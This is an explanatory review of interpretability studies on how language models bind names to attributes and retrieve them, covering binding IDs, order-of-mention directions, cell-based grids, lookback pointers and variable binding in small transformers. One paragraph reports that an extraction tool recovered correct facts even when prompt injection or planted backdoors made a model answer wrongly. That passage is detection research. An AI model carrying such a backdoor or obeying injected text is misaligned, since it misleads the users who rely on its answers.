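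A simplified case with one number per mark shows why this works. After the marks move to the midpoint, they are all 0. The names then get marks x and −x, and the attributes get y and −y. The product of the marks is xy for each correct pair and −xy for each incorrect one. If either x or y is 0, all the products are 0 and the model still has to guess. Only changing both at once helps, so the relevant quantity is the mixed second derivative:

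H = ∇ₓ ∇ᵧ F(x, y), evaluated at x = y = 0

A singular value decomposition, H = U S Vᵀ, then ranks the directions by how strongly they affect the pairing. The columns of U are directions for names, the columns of V are directions for attributes, and S holds their strengths. Keeping the top few columns of U gives the binding subspace for names. The similarity of two tokens with states z and z′ at layer 15 is

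d(z, z′) = zᵀ U S² Uᵀ z′

The tool pairs each attribute with the most similar name. The formula uses U for both tokens, so it depends on names and attributes having marks in similar directions. Separately, Feng and colleagues swapped the parts of two names' states that lie in the binding subspace. This switched the names' attributes, even in prompts with three people, although they had calculated H from prompts with two.

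They fitted the tool to simple English templates that give two people's countries, occupations and favourite foods. They then tested it on the same facts after GPT-3.5-turbo had rewritten them as short stories and translated them into Spanish. They scored the tool with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions that are both true and extracted by the number that are either. If the tool finds five of six true propositions and adds a false one, it scores 5/7, or 0.71. On the stories and translations, it came within 10% of the score from prompting the model.

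Feng and colleagues also tested the tool in three settings where the model's answers contradict the passage. The contradictions came from prompt injection (text in the input meant to redirect the model), backdoors (hidden behaviours learned in training) and gender stereotypes. In all three, the extracted propositions matched the passage better than the model's answers did. The researchers conclude that models often represent the facts correctly but fail to use them in their answers.

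This is less surprising if the misleading instruction comes after the passage. Attention heads can't attend to later tokens, so the instruction could not have changed the states that the tool reads. Gender stereotypes are a harder test because the words that trigger them, such as "nurse", are in the passage itself.

The tool works only for values on its lists, and it infers the relation from the kind of attribute. It treats every country as the place where someone lives and every occupation as someone's job. If a passage gave both the city where Greg was born and the city where he lives, the tool could link both to Greg but could not distinguish his birthplace from his home.

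### Order of mention

In Feng and Steinhardt's prompts, pair 0 is always the pair mentioned first. Their difference vectors may therefore encode order of mention. Dai and colleagues examined this possibility in 2024, using box prompts with seven pairs. Their first principal component, which tracks the order of the boxes, was clearest in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, they took the label of the first box where it appears in the question and shifted its state in steps:

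new state = x + α Bᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here Bx gives the coordinates of the state x along the main components, v is one step along the order direction, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole change. In Llama-2-7B, the change was made at layer 8, with a step of 2.5 and α = 3.

One prompt listed the coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat in seven boxes and asked about the first box. The model's answers moved along the list:

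| Steps added | Object that many places after the coffee | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The third step did not reach the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step can stay within the same range or jump over the next one. Over 1,000 prompts, each object's logit rose and then fell as the number of steps increased, peaking at roughly the expected number. They found the same pattern with five other relations, such as "is sold by".

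The formula changes the states so much that they could fall outside the range the model normally produces. With α = 3, a single step adds 7.5 along the order direction, and the formula also adds three times the state's existing coordinates. A second version of the experiment, closer to ordinary patching, added the average difference between the coordinates of the first box and those of a later box, and the answers shifted in the same way.

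The direction tracks the order of the boxes, not simply their token positions. Adding phrases such as "I will find out that" to the start of a prompt moves every box to a later position but keeps their order. The first component was strongly correlated with order and almost uncorrelated with the length of the added phrase. In another test, repeating a dummy clause made boxes with different places in the order appear at the same token position, and the states still lined up by order.

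But the direction doesn't encode only binding either. In prompts that say only that the coffee and Box Z are "scattered around", the coordinates of each object and the corresponding box were almost as strongly correlated as before. The model must use something else to distinguish whether the coffee is in the box or just near it in the text.

The location of the change also matters. Feng and Steinhardt edited the names and countries in the passage, which altered the stored pairs. Dai and colleagues edited the label in the question, which may leave the stored pairs unchanged and make the model look up a different one. They acknowledge that their study can't explain how the model encodes order in the passage.

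### A grid of entities and relations

An order number for each entity is enough when every entity has one attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied passages in which each has up to four. One of their passages contains these facts:

| | Born in | Lives in | Loves | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
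| Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

Linking Berlin to Gary doesn't specify whether he lives there or was born there. The proposed cell-based binding representation is a grid of entity and relation indices. In this grid, the state at "Berlin" has an entity index of 2, because Gary is the second person, and a relation index of 2, because "lives in" is the second relation.

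The researchers tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on five topics, including cities, jobs and products, with 1,000 short narratives for each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the narratives from tables like the one above. They collected the model's state at each attribute and used PLS to predict the attribute's two indices from it. The fit was best in the middle layers (about 10 to 20), and they chose layer 15 for most experiments. Two to five components were enough for an almost perfect fit, and more added little. Plotting the states along the first two components showed a rough grid, with entities arranged along one direction and relations along another.

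PLS could also predict the indices when the researchers replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 with unevenly spaced numbers such as 1, 5, 30, 100. They conclude that the model encodes order rather than exact numbers. An out-of-order numbering, such as 2, 1, 4, 3, would be a useful comparison, because a linear map with enough components can fit many numberings of a few well-separated groups.

#### What patching did

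The questions gave an example and left the relation unstated. For the table above, a question could be "given like Brad to Houston, Gary to?", and the answer would be Berlin. This wording prevents the model from finding a matching phrase in the passage and copying what follows it.

Dai and colleagues moved the state at an attribute to 10,000 points across the plane of the first two components, and measured the logit of that attribute as the answer at each point. For Berlin, the logit should be highest when the state is in Gary's "lives in" cell and fall as it moves away. The measurements showed such cells, although some were missing for certain subjects. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is due to too few sample points or dimensions, or to poorly chosen settings.

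They also added a multiple of each state's own coordinates along the grid directions, which greatly reduced accuracy. Adding the same multiples along random directions had little effect. This is a stronger control than swapping a random subspace between two prompts because the random change is about as large as the real one, provided the two sets of directions have the same scale.

Patching one index at a time gave more specific results. In another passage, a table is manufactured in Australia, and a brush is manufactured in China and designed in France. The question pairs the table with Australia and asks for the corresponding country for the brush, which is China. Shifting the relation index at "Australia" from 1 to 2 should turn the question into one about design, with the answer France. On average, shifts like this lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer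 expected after the shift. Shifting the entity index at the name in the question, or either index at the final token, also had the predicted effect.

#### What the relation index encodes

The researchers describe the relation index as the order in which the passage introduces the relations. But in their examples, the relations for a subject always come in the same order, so relation 1 for cities is always "born in". A direction that separated the relations by meaning would predict this index just as well.

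The researchers shuffled the facts about the second and third entities, so that one person's favourite city came before his birthplace. A map fitted to the original passages still predicted the indices well in the shuffled ones (R² of about 0.8). The index therefore depends on the relation rather than on each attribute's place in its sentence. But the facts about the first entity still introduced the relations in the usual order, so the model could have been using either that order or the relations' meaning.

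Another test varied which relations had similar meanings. Some passages gave a person two jobs he does and two he dislikes, while others gave one he does and three he dislikes. Attributes with similar relations had similar coordinates, and these groupings changed with the meanings even though the number of attributes stayed the same. So meaning affects the coordinates. Reversing the order in which the first entity introduces its relations would show whether order also affects them.

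In a shorter version of the paper with the same title, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui report that a map fitted to one subject usually predicts the indices in another with an R² between 0.45 and 0.8. This transfer is some evidence for order, since relation 1 is "born in" for cities and "manufactured in" for products. But those two relations also have related meanings.

The full paper reports much better transfer after adding a translation vector to each state. That result is weak evidence for a shared grid, because the formula uses a separate vector for each cell:

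translation for a cell = average state in that cell for the first subject − average state in that cell for the second

Adding a cell's translation vector moves that cell's average state exactly to the position the map predicts. Choosing the vector requires knowing the cell, so the vector itself adds information about the indices. The researchers found that, for some pairs of subjects, the translation vectors alone predicted the indices better than the untranslated states did. Using the same vector for all cells would be a fairer test.

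The entity index has better support. The researchers built 13 patterns with different combinations of entities and relations, and R² stayed at about 0.95. They also repeated the gender-bias test that Feng and colleagues had used for their probes. In one passage, the CEO lives in Canada and the person living in Canada is female, so the CEO must be a woman. The entity index at "female" identified the right person 94% of the time when the facts went against the stereotype and 95% when they agreed with it, both higher than the average accuracy of the earlier probes. But on a collection of real documents, the method found the indices only where the text resembled its training examples.

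### Rival accounts or one account in more detail

For a passage with one attribute per entity, the three accounts largely agree, because the binding IDs 0, 1 and 2 also give the order of the entities and a second index would add no information. The grid study shows that a simple prompt can hide part of the code. In its simplest patterns, the relation alone identified each attribute, so a single component was enough. A map fitted to richer patterns transferred poorly to these passages unless the researchers used it for only the relation index.

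The grid also helps show whether an attribute carries its own order number or that of its entity. Portland is the eighth city in the passage about Brad, Gary and James, but its entity index is 2 because it belongs to Gary. In some narratives, the researchers gave one fact about every entity before returning to the first. PLS still recovered the entity index, and maps fitted to one arrangement largely worked on the others. A simple count of attributes can't explain these results, so a binding ID may be the order number of an entity, which the model also stores at each of that entity's attributes.

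On this reading, the later studies mostly describe the same code in more detail, but a few results don't fit neatly. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model could distinguish two pairs when their marks were widely separated points anywhere on a plane. If the marks were only positions along a line, moving them at right angles to it would not help, so this result suggests that the model can use more than order. The order direction also remains when a passage mentions a box and an object without binding them, so a binding must involve more than an order number. Neither order nor a grid explains why the multiple-choice states carry the letter itself.

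The studies also edited different states in different models:

| Study | Models | Where the main edits were | What the mark encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt, 2023 | LLaMA up to 65B, Pythia, Tulu-13b | Names and attributes in the passage | An abstract number for each pair |
| Feng and colleagues, 2024 | Tulu-2-13b | Names and attributes in the passage | The same, as a subspace with a measure of similarity |
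| Dai and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B, Llama3-8B, Float-7B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B | The entity in the question | Order of mention |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | Attributes in the passage, and the question | An entity index and a relation index |

Researchers have found the order direction in models as recent as Llama 3, and the related entity index in Qwen3, from 2025. The 2026 study did not repeat the original test of position independence or the multiple-choice experiment on these newer models. All of them are also small by current standards, so these results don't show whether the largest models of 2026 mark pairs in the same way.

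## How the model retrieves the bound value

The marks on the coffee and Box Z help only if the model can use them to answer the question. It has to turn the letter Z into a reference to the right place in the passage, then retrieve "coffee" from there.

### The entity-tracking circuit

The 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues gave an early map of this route in LLaMA-7B. They worked backwards from the answer with path patching, first finding the attention heads that most directly affect the right object's probability, then the heads that feed into those, and so on. This gave four groups, which work in this order:

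1. At the "Z" in the passage, heads collect information about that clause.
2. At the "Z" in the question, heads copy this information from the earlier "Z".
3. At the final "the", heads copy it from the question's "Z".
4. Also at the final "the", later heads use it in their queries to find "coffee", and copy the word.

The word "coffee" therefore goes straight from its own position to the end of the prompt, and the labels only help the model find it. To see what information the labels pass on, the researchers changed one aspect of the prompt at a time and searched for the heads that carried the change. These heads carried the queried box's position in the list, not its letter or contents.

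The circuit has 72 heads. With the output of every other head fixed at its average, LLaMA-7B still matched its full accuracy of 66%. In the two versions trained on arithmetic, the same 72 heads reached 72–73%, compared with 82% for the full models. Separate searches in those versions found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. Random sets of 72 heads scored at most 1%, far below the 14% expected from guessing. They are a weak baseline because models limited to them mostly stopped naming objects from the prompt.

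### Lookbacks: address, pointer and payload

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a more general pattern, which they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "second box". One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later token where the model needs that information. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the query and key match, the head copies the payload to the later token.

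This suits a model that reads from left to right. The question naming the box comes after the items, so the model stores an address with each item and searches only when it reaches the question.

Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and short stories about beliefs. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The question asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers proposed that the model answers with two lookbacks:

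- **Binding lookback:** The position of "coffee" holds the addresses "second character" and "second object", with "second drink" as the payload. The question names Carla and the cup, which provide matching pointers, so the model retrieves "second drink".
- **Answer lookback:** "Second drink" now serves as the pointer, and the model retrieves the word "coffee".

A patching experiment separates the pointer from the payload in the answer lookback. It uses a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new. The answer to this story is "tea", the first drink. The experiment patches the state at the final colon from this story into the original. If that state holds the word itself, the model should answer "tea". If it holds the pointer "first drink", the model should follow it in the original story and answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

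Patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore follows the pointer between layers 52 and 56. Two more experiments located the earlier steps:

| States patched | How the other story differs | Layers where the answer became "beer" | What the states hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drinks | The two sentences swap places | 33–38 | Addresses and payload of the binding lookback |
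| Characters and objects, with the drinks' states held fixed | Characters and objects swap places, and the drinks are new | 20–34 | The references that the model later copies |

In the second experiment, the answer changed only if the researchers held the drinks' states fixed. Otherwise, the patch changed both the address and the pointer, so they still matched. Feng and Steinhardt had seen the same effect when they swapped the marks on both names and countries, which restored the correct answers.

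A mismatch between address and pointer also shows up in stories that say whether one character can see the other. The researchers patched activations from a story where Bob can observe Carla into one where he can't, to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens did. A lookback would produce this result, because patching only one set leaves an old pointer with a new address, or the reverse.

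These experiments used only two-character stories that the model had answered correctly. Because each story had two drinks, the experiments can't distinguish a pointer to the second drink from a pointer to the last one.

### Redirecting the pointer after a swap

When a prompt swaps the contents of two boxes, the model could update its stored bindings immediately, or keep them and redirect the pointer when it processes the question. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested which happens using prompts that put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then swap the items in Boxes S and R and ask what Box R contains.

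Their results from four Gemma and Llama models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, support redirection. Patching the full stop after the swap instruction had a weaker effect than patching the colon just before the answer. Information about the word "sock" also moved directly from its original position to the end, without passing through an updated representation of Box R. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads.

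Oh and Demberg also tested whether binding IDs appear in the queries and keys, as a lookback requires. In one group of heads, they calculated the average difference between two binding IDs and added it to the queries, the keys or both. The table shows how far Gemma-2-9B's attention and answer moved towards the other binding.

| What they changed | Log ratio of attention | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
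| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Queries | 2.66 | 4.25 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 |
| Both queries and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 |

Changing the queries or the keys alone redirected the heads' attention, while changing both restored the match and left attention almost unchanged. This pattern was much weaker in Gemma-3-12B. In the two Llama models, changing the queries had little effect on attention, and changing both did not cancel the effect of changing the keys. The experiment therefore supports matching by binding ID in Gemma, but does not show how these heads find the right place in Llama.

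*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also concludes that models reread a binding from its source when they need it to answer a question. In prompts that gave colours to two entities, the first entity's state revealed its own colours only slightly better than the other entity's. This advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

### Three kinds of pointer

In short lists, an order number is enough to find the right item. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups, where each group is a set of items bound together, such as an object and its box. They found that models combine three mechanisms:

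- **Positional:** The pointer holds the queried group's place in the list. The model retrieves the answer from whichever group is in that place.
- **Lexical:** The pointer holds the item named in the question. The model retrieves whatever is bound to that item.
- **Reflexive:** The pointer refers to the answer token itself. The model retrieves that token if it appears in the prompt.

All three normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers patched the state at the last token between prompts like these:

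| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that receives the state | bottle in C | pen in A | ball in Q | rock in N | Which box is the rock in? | N |
| Prompt that supplies the state | bottle in Q | ball in A | pen in C | rock in N | Which box is the pen in? | C |

The question in the supplying prompt is about the pen, which is third in that prompt's list and in Box C. If the patched state holds a positional pointer, the model looks up the third group in the receiving prompt and outputs "Q". With a lexical pointer, it outputs "A", the pen's box in the receiving prompt. With a reflexive pointer, it outputs "C". If the patch has no effect, the output remains "N".

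The answer "C" is ambiguous because the patched state might already contain the retrieved letter. The researchers therefore also used supplying prompts whose answers did not appear in the receiving prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, patching the last layer before retrieval did not make the model output the missing word, but patching one layer later did. The earlier state must have held a pointer to the word, and that pointer had nothing to point to in the receiving prompt.

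#### Why a model needs the reflexive mechanism

Suppose the prompt says "Tim loves tea" and asks who loves tea. Attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so the state at "tea" can hold a pointer to Tim. A search for "tea" can't find Tim directly, because the state at "Tim" can't record that tea comes next. The model instead copies the pointer from the first "tea" to the "tea" in the question, and then to the last token.

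Attention knockout experiments support this. When the answer came first in its group, the researchers blocked attention from the question's item to its earlier mention and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B cut accuracy to 6%. In prompts where the lexical mechanism could work, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention in every layer from the question's item to all the items in the list.

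The coffee prompt also puts the answer first, so its pointer may refer to "coffee" itself. A reflexive pointer like this could also explain the exception Feng and Steinhardt found in multiple-choice prompts, where the state at an option such as "Negative" carried information about the letter before it.

#### Why position blurs in the middle

With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B almost always followed the positional pointer when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% of the time when it pointed to the middle of the list. The model mostly used the reflexive mechanism instead when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism when the answer came last. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups near the one the positional pointer indicated.

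Linear classifiers could easily identify the first and last groups from their states, but the states of the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists, which may explain the pattern. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also padded shorter lists with filler until they were as long as the prompts with 20 groups. The pattern barely changed, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

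### How well the three mechanisms fit together

To describe how the mechanisms combine, the researchers fitted a formula for the logit of the item in group i:

logit(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ(p) is a quadratic function of p, so the curve can be wider when p is in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms therefore each raise the logit of a single group, while the positional mechanism raises the logits of p and its neighbours.

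For each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, the researchers averaged the model's answer probabilities over 150 patches. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on others. The table shows how similar the formula's predictions are to Gemma-2-2B's probabilities in a task about musicians, with 1 meaning identical.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
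|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with no blur in position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, with no blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

An account that uses only position, without blur, does worse than giving every group the same probability. The 0.95 for the full formula comes from comparing it with averages, so it does not mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The researchers also fitted the formula to patched runs where the pointers point to different items, which doesn't happen in ordinary prompts. When they made the positional pointer match the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently chose the item both pointed to.

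The general pattern held in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on two of the tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten. They also varied the wording of each group, for example changing "is stored in box" to "ended up in box", and got the same results in both models they tested this way.

### The letters of multiple-choice questions

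A multiple-choice question adds a step to retrieval. If the prompt says that corn is yellow, asks for its colour, and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D, the model has to pick "yellow" and then output "A". Researchers call the link between an option and its letter "symbol binding".

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that this step can fail by itself. Every model tested could name the colour with 100% accuracy, but some did poorly at giving its letter. The paper also reports that Lieberum and colleagues (2023) had found "correct letter heads" in Chinchilla-70B, a closed model. These heads attend from the last token to the correct letter and raise its score according to its place in the order of letters. The finding only partly held for labels other than A to D.

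Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the last token's state between versions of a question that put the right answer in different positions. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching the state after layer 24 switched the letter the model chose, both in the colour task and in a benchmark of everyday sentence completions. Across the three model families in the study, one to three middle layers had this effect, mainly through their attention heads.

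The researchers also applied the model's final output step to states from earlier layers to see which tokens would score highest. The correct letter's score rose most a few layers after the patching effect appeared. When the labels were unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes gave higher scores to A to D at first and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. This would make sense if the model first selected a position in the list and then retrieved its label.

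Moving the right answer changes both its place and its letter, so these patches can't show which of the two the state holds. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated them by shuffling the letters while leaving the options in order. They trained probes to identify the right answer in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using school science questions. In the middle layers, the probes could identify the right option's place, but not its new letter, from the state just after the last option. In the late layers, close to the answer, they could identify the letter but not the place.

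Patching only partly supports this order of events. Replacing the part of the state that the probes used had almost no effect just after the last option, and a large effect only at the opening bracket before the answer. The early signal may therefore be present without controlling the answer letter in the form that the probes detect.

A direction marking whether an individual option is correct did affect the answer. In the Llama model, copying its value between options with the same letter restored 75–87% of the right letter's lost logit, while copying it between options with the same text restored nothing. Wong and colleagues conclude that this direction is tied to the letter. But the same text is correct in both prompts, so copying between options with that text only replaces one "correct" value with another. A direction that marks only whether an option is correct would give the same result.

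Wong and colleagues also cite evidence from Mueller and colleagues (2025) that models find the correct option's order index and then use it to retrieve that option's letter, which would make symbol binding another lookback.

### Where retrieval fails

Models often use information from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information near its ends. The blurred positional pointer may help explain this "lost in the middle" effect. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler between the groups, Gemma-2-2B relied less on the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

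A blurred pointer doesn't have to cause a wrong answer, because the other two mechanisms can still find the right item. Gemma-2-2B answered 98% of the questions correctly before the knockout experiments. A direct test would check whether the model's ordinary mistakes in long lists tend to be items next to the right one.

Many models use rotary position embeddings in every layer, but some recent ones vary how they encode position between layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models and 29 tasks. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 models with rotary embeddings in every layer, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in all nine models that vary the encoding. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. Earlier findings that models rely mainly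 on order may therefore not apply to newer designs.

To isolate the effect of position encoding, Enouen and Galhotra compared three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. In two of them, half of the layers could attend only to a 128-token window. One of those two used rotary embeddings only in the short-window layers, so the layers that could attend to the whole prompt had no position encoding.

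The researchers tested two kinds of retrieval. In the first, the model had to find the value for one key among four similar keys, each made of four words. In the second, it had to return all the values for a key. The table gives results for the versions trained on 16,000-token prompts. The positional ratio is the number of positional answers in the patching test divided by the number of lexical and reflexive answers.

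| Design | Positional ratio | Probe accuracy for order | One of four keys, two words shared | All values for a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, rotary in all layers | 0.30 | 94.8% | 84.6% | 35.0% |
| Half short-window, rotary in all layers | 0.40 | 91.6% | 75.4% | 44.0% |
| Half short-window, rotary only in those layers | 0.14 | 82.7% | 57.4% | 80.8% |

The third model relied least on position. It was also the worst at choosing between similar keys and the best at returning all the values, as Enouen and Galhotra expected from a model that searches by content. But the second model did worse than the first with similar keys, even though it relied more on position. The positional ratio alone can't explain that, and the short attention window probably also hurts performance.

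The comparison also doesn't change the mechanism within a single model. A stronger test would be to increase the order signal in the third model and check whether that model then confuses fewer keys.

*Slot Machines* (2026) finds that a single token's state can hold information about more than one entity, but that later computations can't always use it. Some failures may therefore be unrelated to the choice of pointer.

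## Variable assignments in small transformers trained from scratch

The experiments on Llama, Gemma and Qwen start with finished models, and nobody designed their training to teach binding. Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch can choose every example it learns from and save copies during training to see when a mechanism for binding appears.

### Programs with chains of assignments

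Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs of 17 lines. (Yiwei Wu is not the Wu who wrote the defence of DAS, though Geiger worked on both papers.) Each of the first 16 lines gives a variable either a digit or the value of an earlier variable, and the last line asks for one variable's value. A shortened program could read:

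```
b = 8
d = 3
q = b
h = d
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z refers to q, q refers to b, and b is 8. This chain has three assignments, or hops. The lines about d and h form a distractor chain, which doesn't affect the answer. Other distractors branch off the correct chain, as "m = q" would here.

The queried variable's chain has one to four hops, with each length equally common. In early experiments with simpler programs, models learned shortcuts such as outputting the digit at the end of the longest chain. The researchers therefore made the probability of extending a chain proportional to the cube of its length, so that most programs contain several long chains.

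The model has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and 37.8 million parameters. After training on 450,000 programs, it got over 99.9% of 49,000 test programs right. A second model, trained without 10% of the possible variable-digit pairs, learned about as well, so memorising pairs can't explain the result.

### Three phases of training

| Training steps | Test accuracy | What the model does |
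|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but has no system for choosing it |
| 1,200–14,000 | Rises to 56% | Often answers with the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | Rises from 56% to over 99% | Follows the chain |

In the second phase, the model was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. Guessing from the early lines works because long chains tend to start there. Accuracy improved more slowly on programs with one hop, since their answer can be on any line. Six training runs with different random starting points all went through the same phases.

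Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer one reason why an early habit can delay later learning. Let A be the weight an attention head gives to the token it ought to read, and s that token's score before the softmax. The gradient that training uses to adjust s is

∂L/∂s = A × (∂L/∂A − the sum over positions k of A(k) × ∂L/∂A(k))

where L is the loss. If the head already gives nearly all its attention to another token, A is close to zero and so is the gradient. Training then barely raises s, even when the answer is wrong. In Zhao and Du's own small transformer, trained on artificial code, accuracy rose as attention moved from symbols such as "=" to the variables.

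On this account, the early habit has to weaken before the model can learn anything better. But Wu and colleagues' model kept its line-1 rule to the end of training. Always reading line 1 may limit what one head learns without stopping heads in later layers from learning to follow chains.

### One program, position by position

Wu and colleagues traced the value through the model by patching in states from counterfactual programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain, such as b = 5 instead of b = 8. They counted a patch as successful if the model output the new digit.

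Patching had large effects at the right-hand side of each assignment in the chain, then at the "z" in the query and the final colon. A model that reads from left to right could resolve the chain at these positions. At the "b" in "q = b", the line "b = 8" has already appeared, so an attention head can copy the 8 to that position. A head at the "q" in "z = q" can then copy it from there.

The table combines the layers and heads found over many programs and applies them to this example. "Head 6.5" means head 5 in layer 6.

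| Position | Layers where its state matters most | Heads that bring the value there |
|---|---|---|
| "8" in b = 8 | 6 | None, since the digit is already there |
| "b" in q = b | 7–8 | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| "q" in z = q | 8–9 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| "z" in the query | 10 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Final colon | After the last attention layer | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

The researchers patched the heads only in programs whose answer comes after line 2, where the early-line rules fail. They didn't trace each head on this program. Head 8.3 takes part in the second and third hops, which suggests that the model uses the same operation for different links of a chain.

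This account works less well for longer chains. In four-hop programs, the patching effect disappeared after the second assignment, yet the model still answered correctly. The model also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer wasn't on the first two lines, even though layers 6 to 9 couldn't pass a value along 13 assignments one at a time. But the 13-hop programs may have been easier than they look. If they had the usual 16 assignments, at most three lines were outside the chain, including lines 1 and 2, so the model had few wrong digits to choose from.

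Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read every variable's value from the state at the end of each line. Even in the best layer, the probes got only 31% of the assigned values right. The researchers conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs for the answer. But the query comes last, so the states before it can't depend on which variable it names. It seems more likely that the model stores each value at the line that assigns it, while the probes were trained to read all the values from one vector.

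### Subspaces for numbers and names

The state at the "8" in "b = 8" has to carry the name b as well as the number so that the model can match a later "b" to that line. Wu and colleagues looked for these two pieces of information in separate subspaces. They reduced the states at the right-hand sides to 256 principal components, leaving out programs with the answer on line 1. They trained one linear classifier to predict the number on the right and another to predict the variable on the left. In both classifiers, they penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero and so selects a few components.

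The first classifier selected 10 components, the same as the number of digits, and the second selected 26, the same as the number of letters. Swapping only the number components between a program and its counterfactual had the predicted effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name components had it 87.08% of the time. In lookback terms, the name is the address and the number is the payload.

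The paper reports no swaps of randomly chosen components or of the remaining ones, so it is hard to say how much of each variable these subspaces hold. Plots of the states do show the subspaces forming during training. By the last step, the states had separated into clusters for different digits and letters. These clusters were much less distinct at step 1,200.

### The early rule stays in place

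The model kept its line-1 rule after it learned to follow chains. In programs with two or more hops and the answer on line 1, the first layers still move the digit directly to the final colon rather than through the chain. Patching the colon at layer 2 in line-1 programs worked over 80% of the time throughout training. The line-2 rule faded, and the chain mechanism took over its cases. The chain mechanism therefore supplements the line-1 rule, and overrides it when line 1 has the wrong digit.

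The two mechanisms generalized differently to programs of other lengths. Accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, it dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The simple rule depended on the length of the training programs, although it looks as if it should work at any length.

*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a similar build-up in a small transformer that adds numbers on a clock-like scale, where counting past the largest number returns to zero. The paper analyzes a simplified model that can already add plain numbers. Training this model on problems with one variable adjusts its second attention layer to find the variable's value, so the model can reuse the addition it learned earlier.

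### Algebra with tokens that have no fixed meaning

A digit in these programs always means the same number. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removes even this fixed meaning. Its model reads facts such as "kk = m", where each letter stands for an element of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into one. For example, the hours 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock form a group under addition, in which 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 0. In one sequence k, m and t might stand for 1, 2 and 0, and in the next they might stand for different elements, so the model has to work out their roles from the facts.

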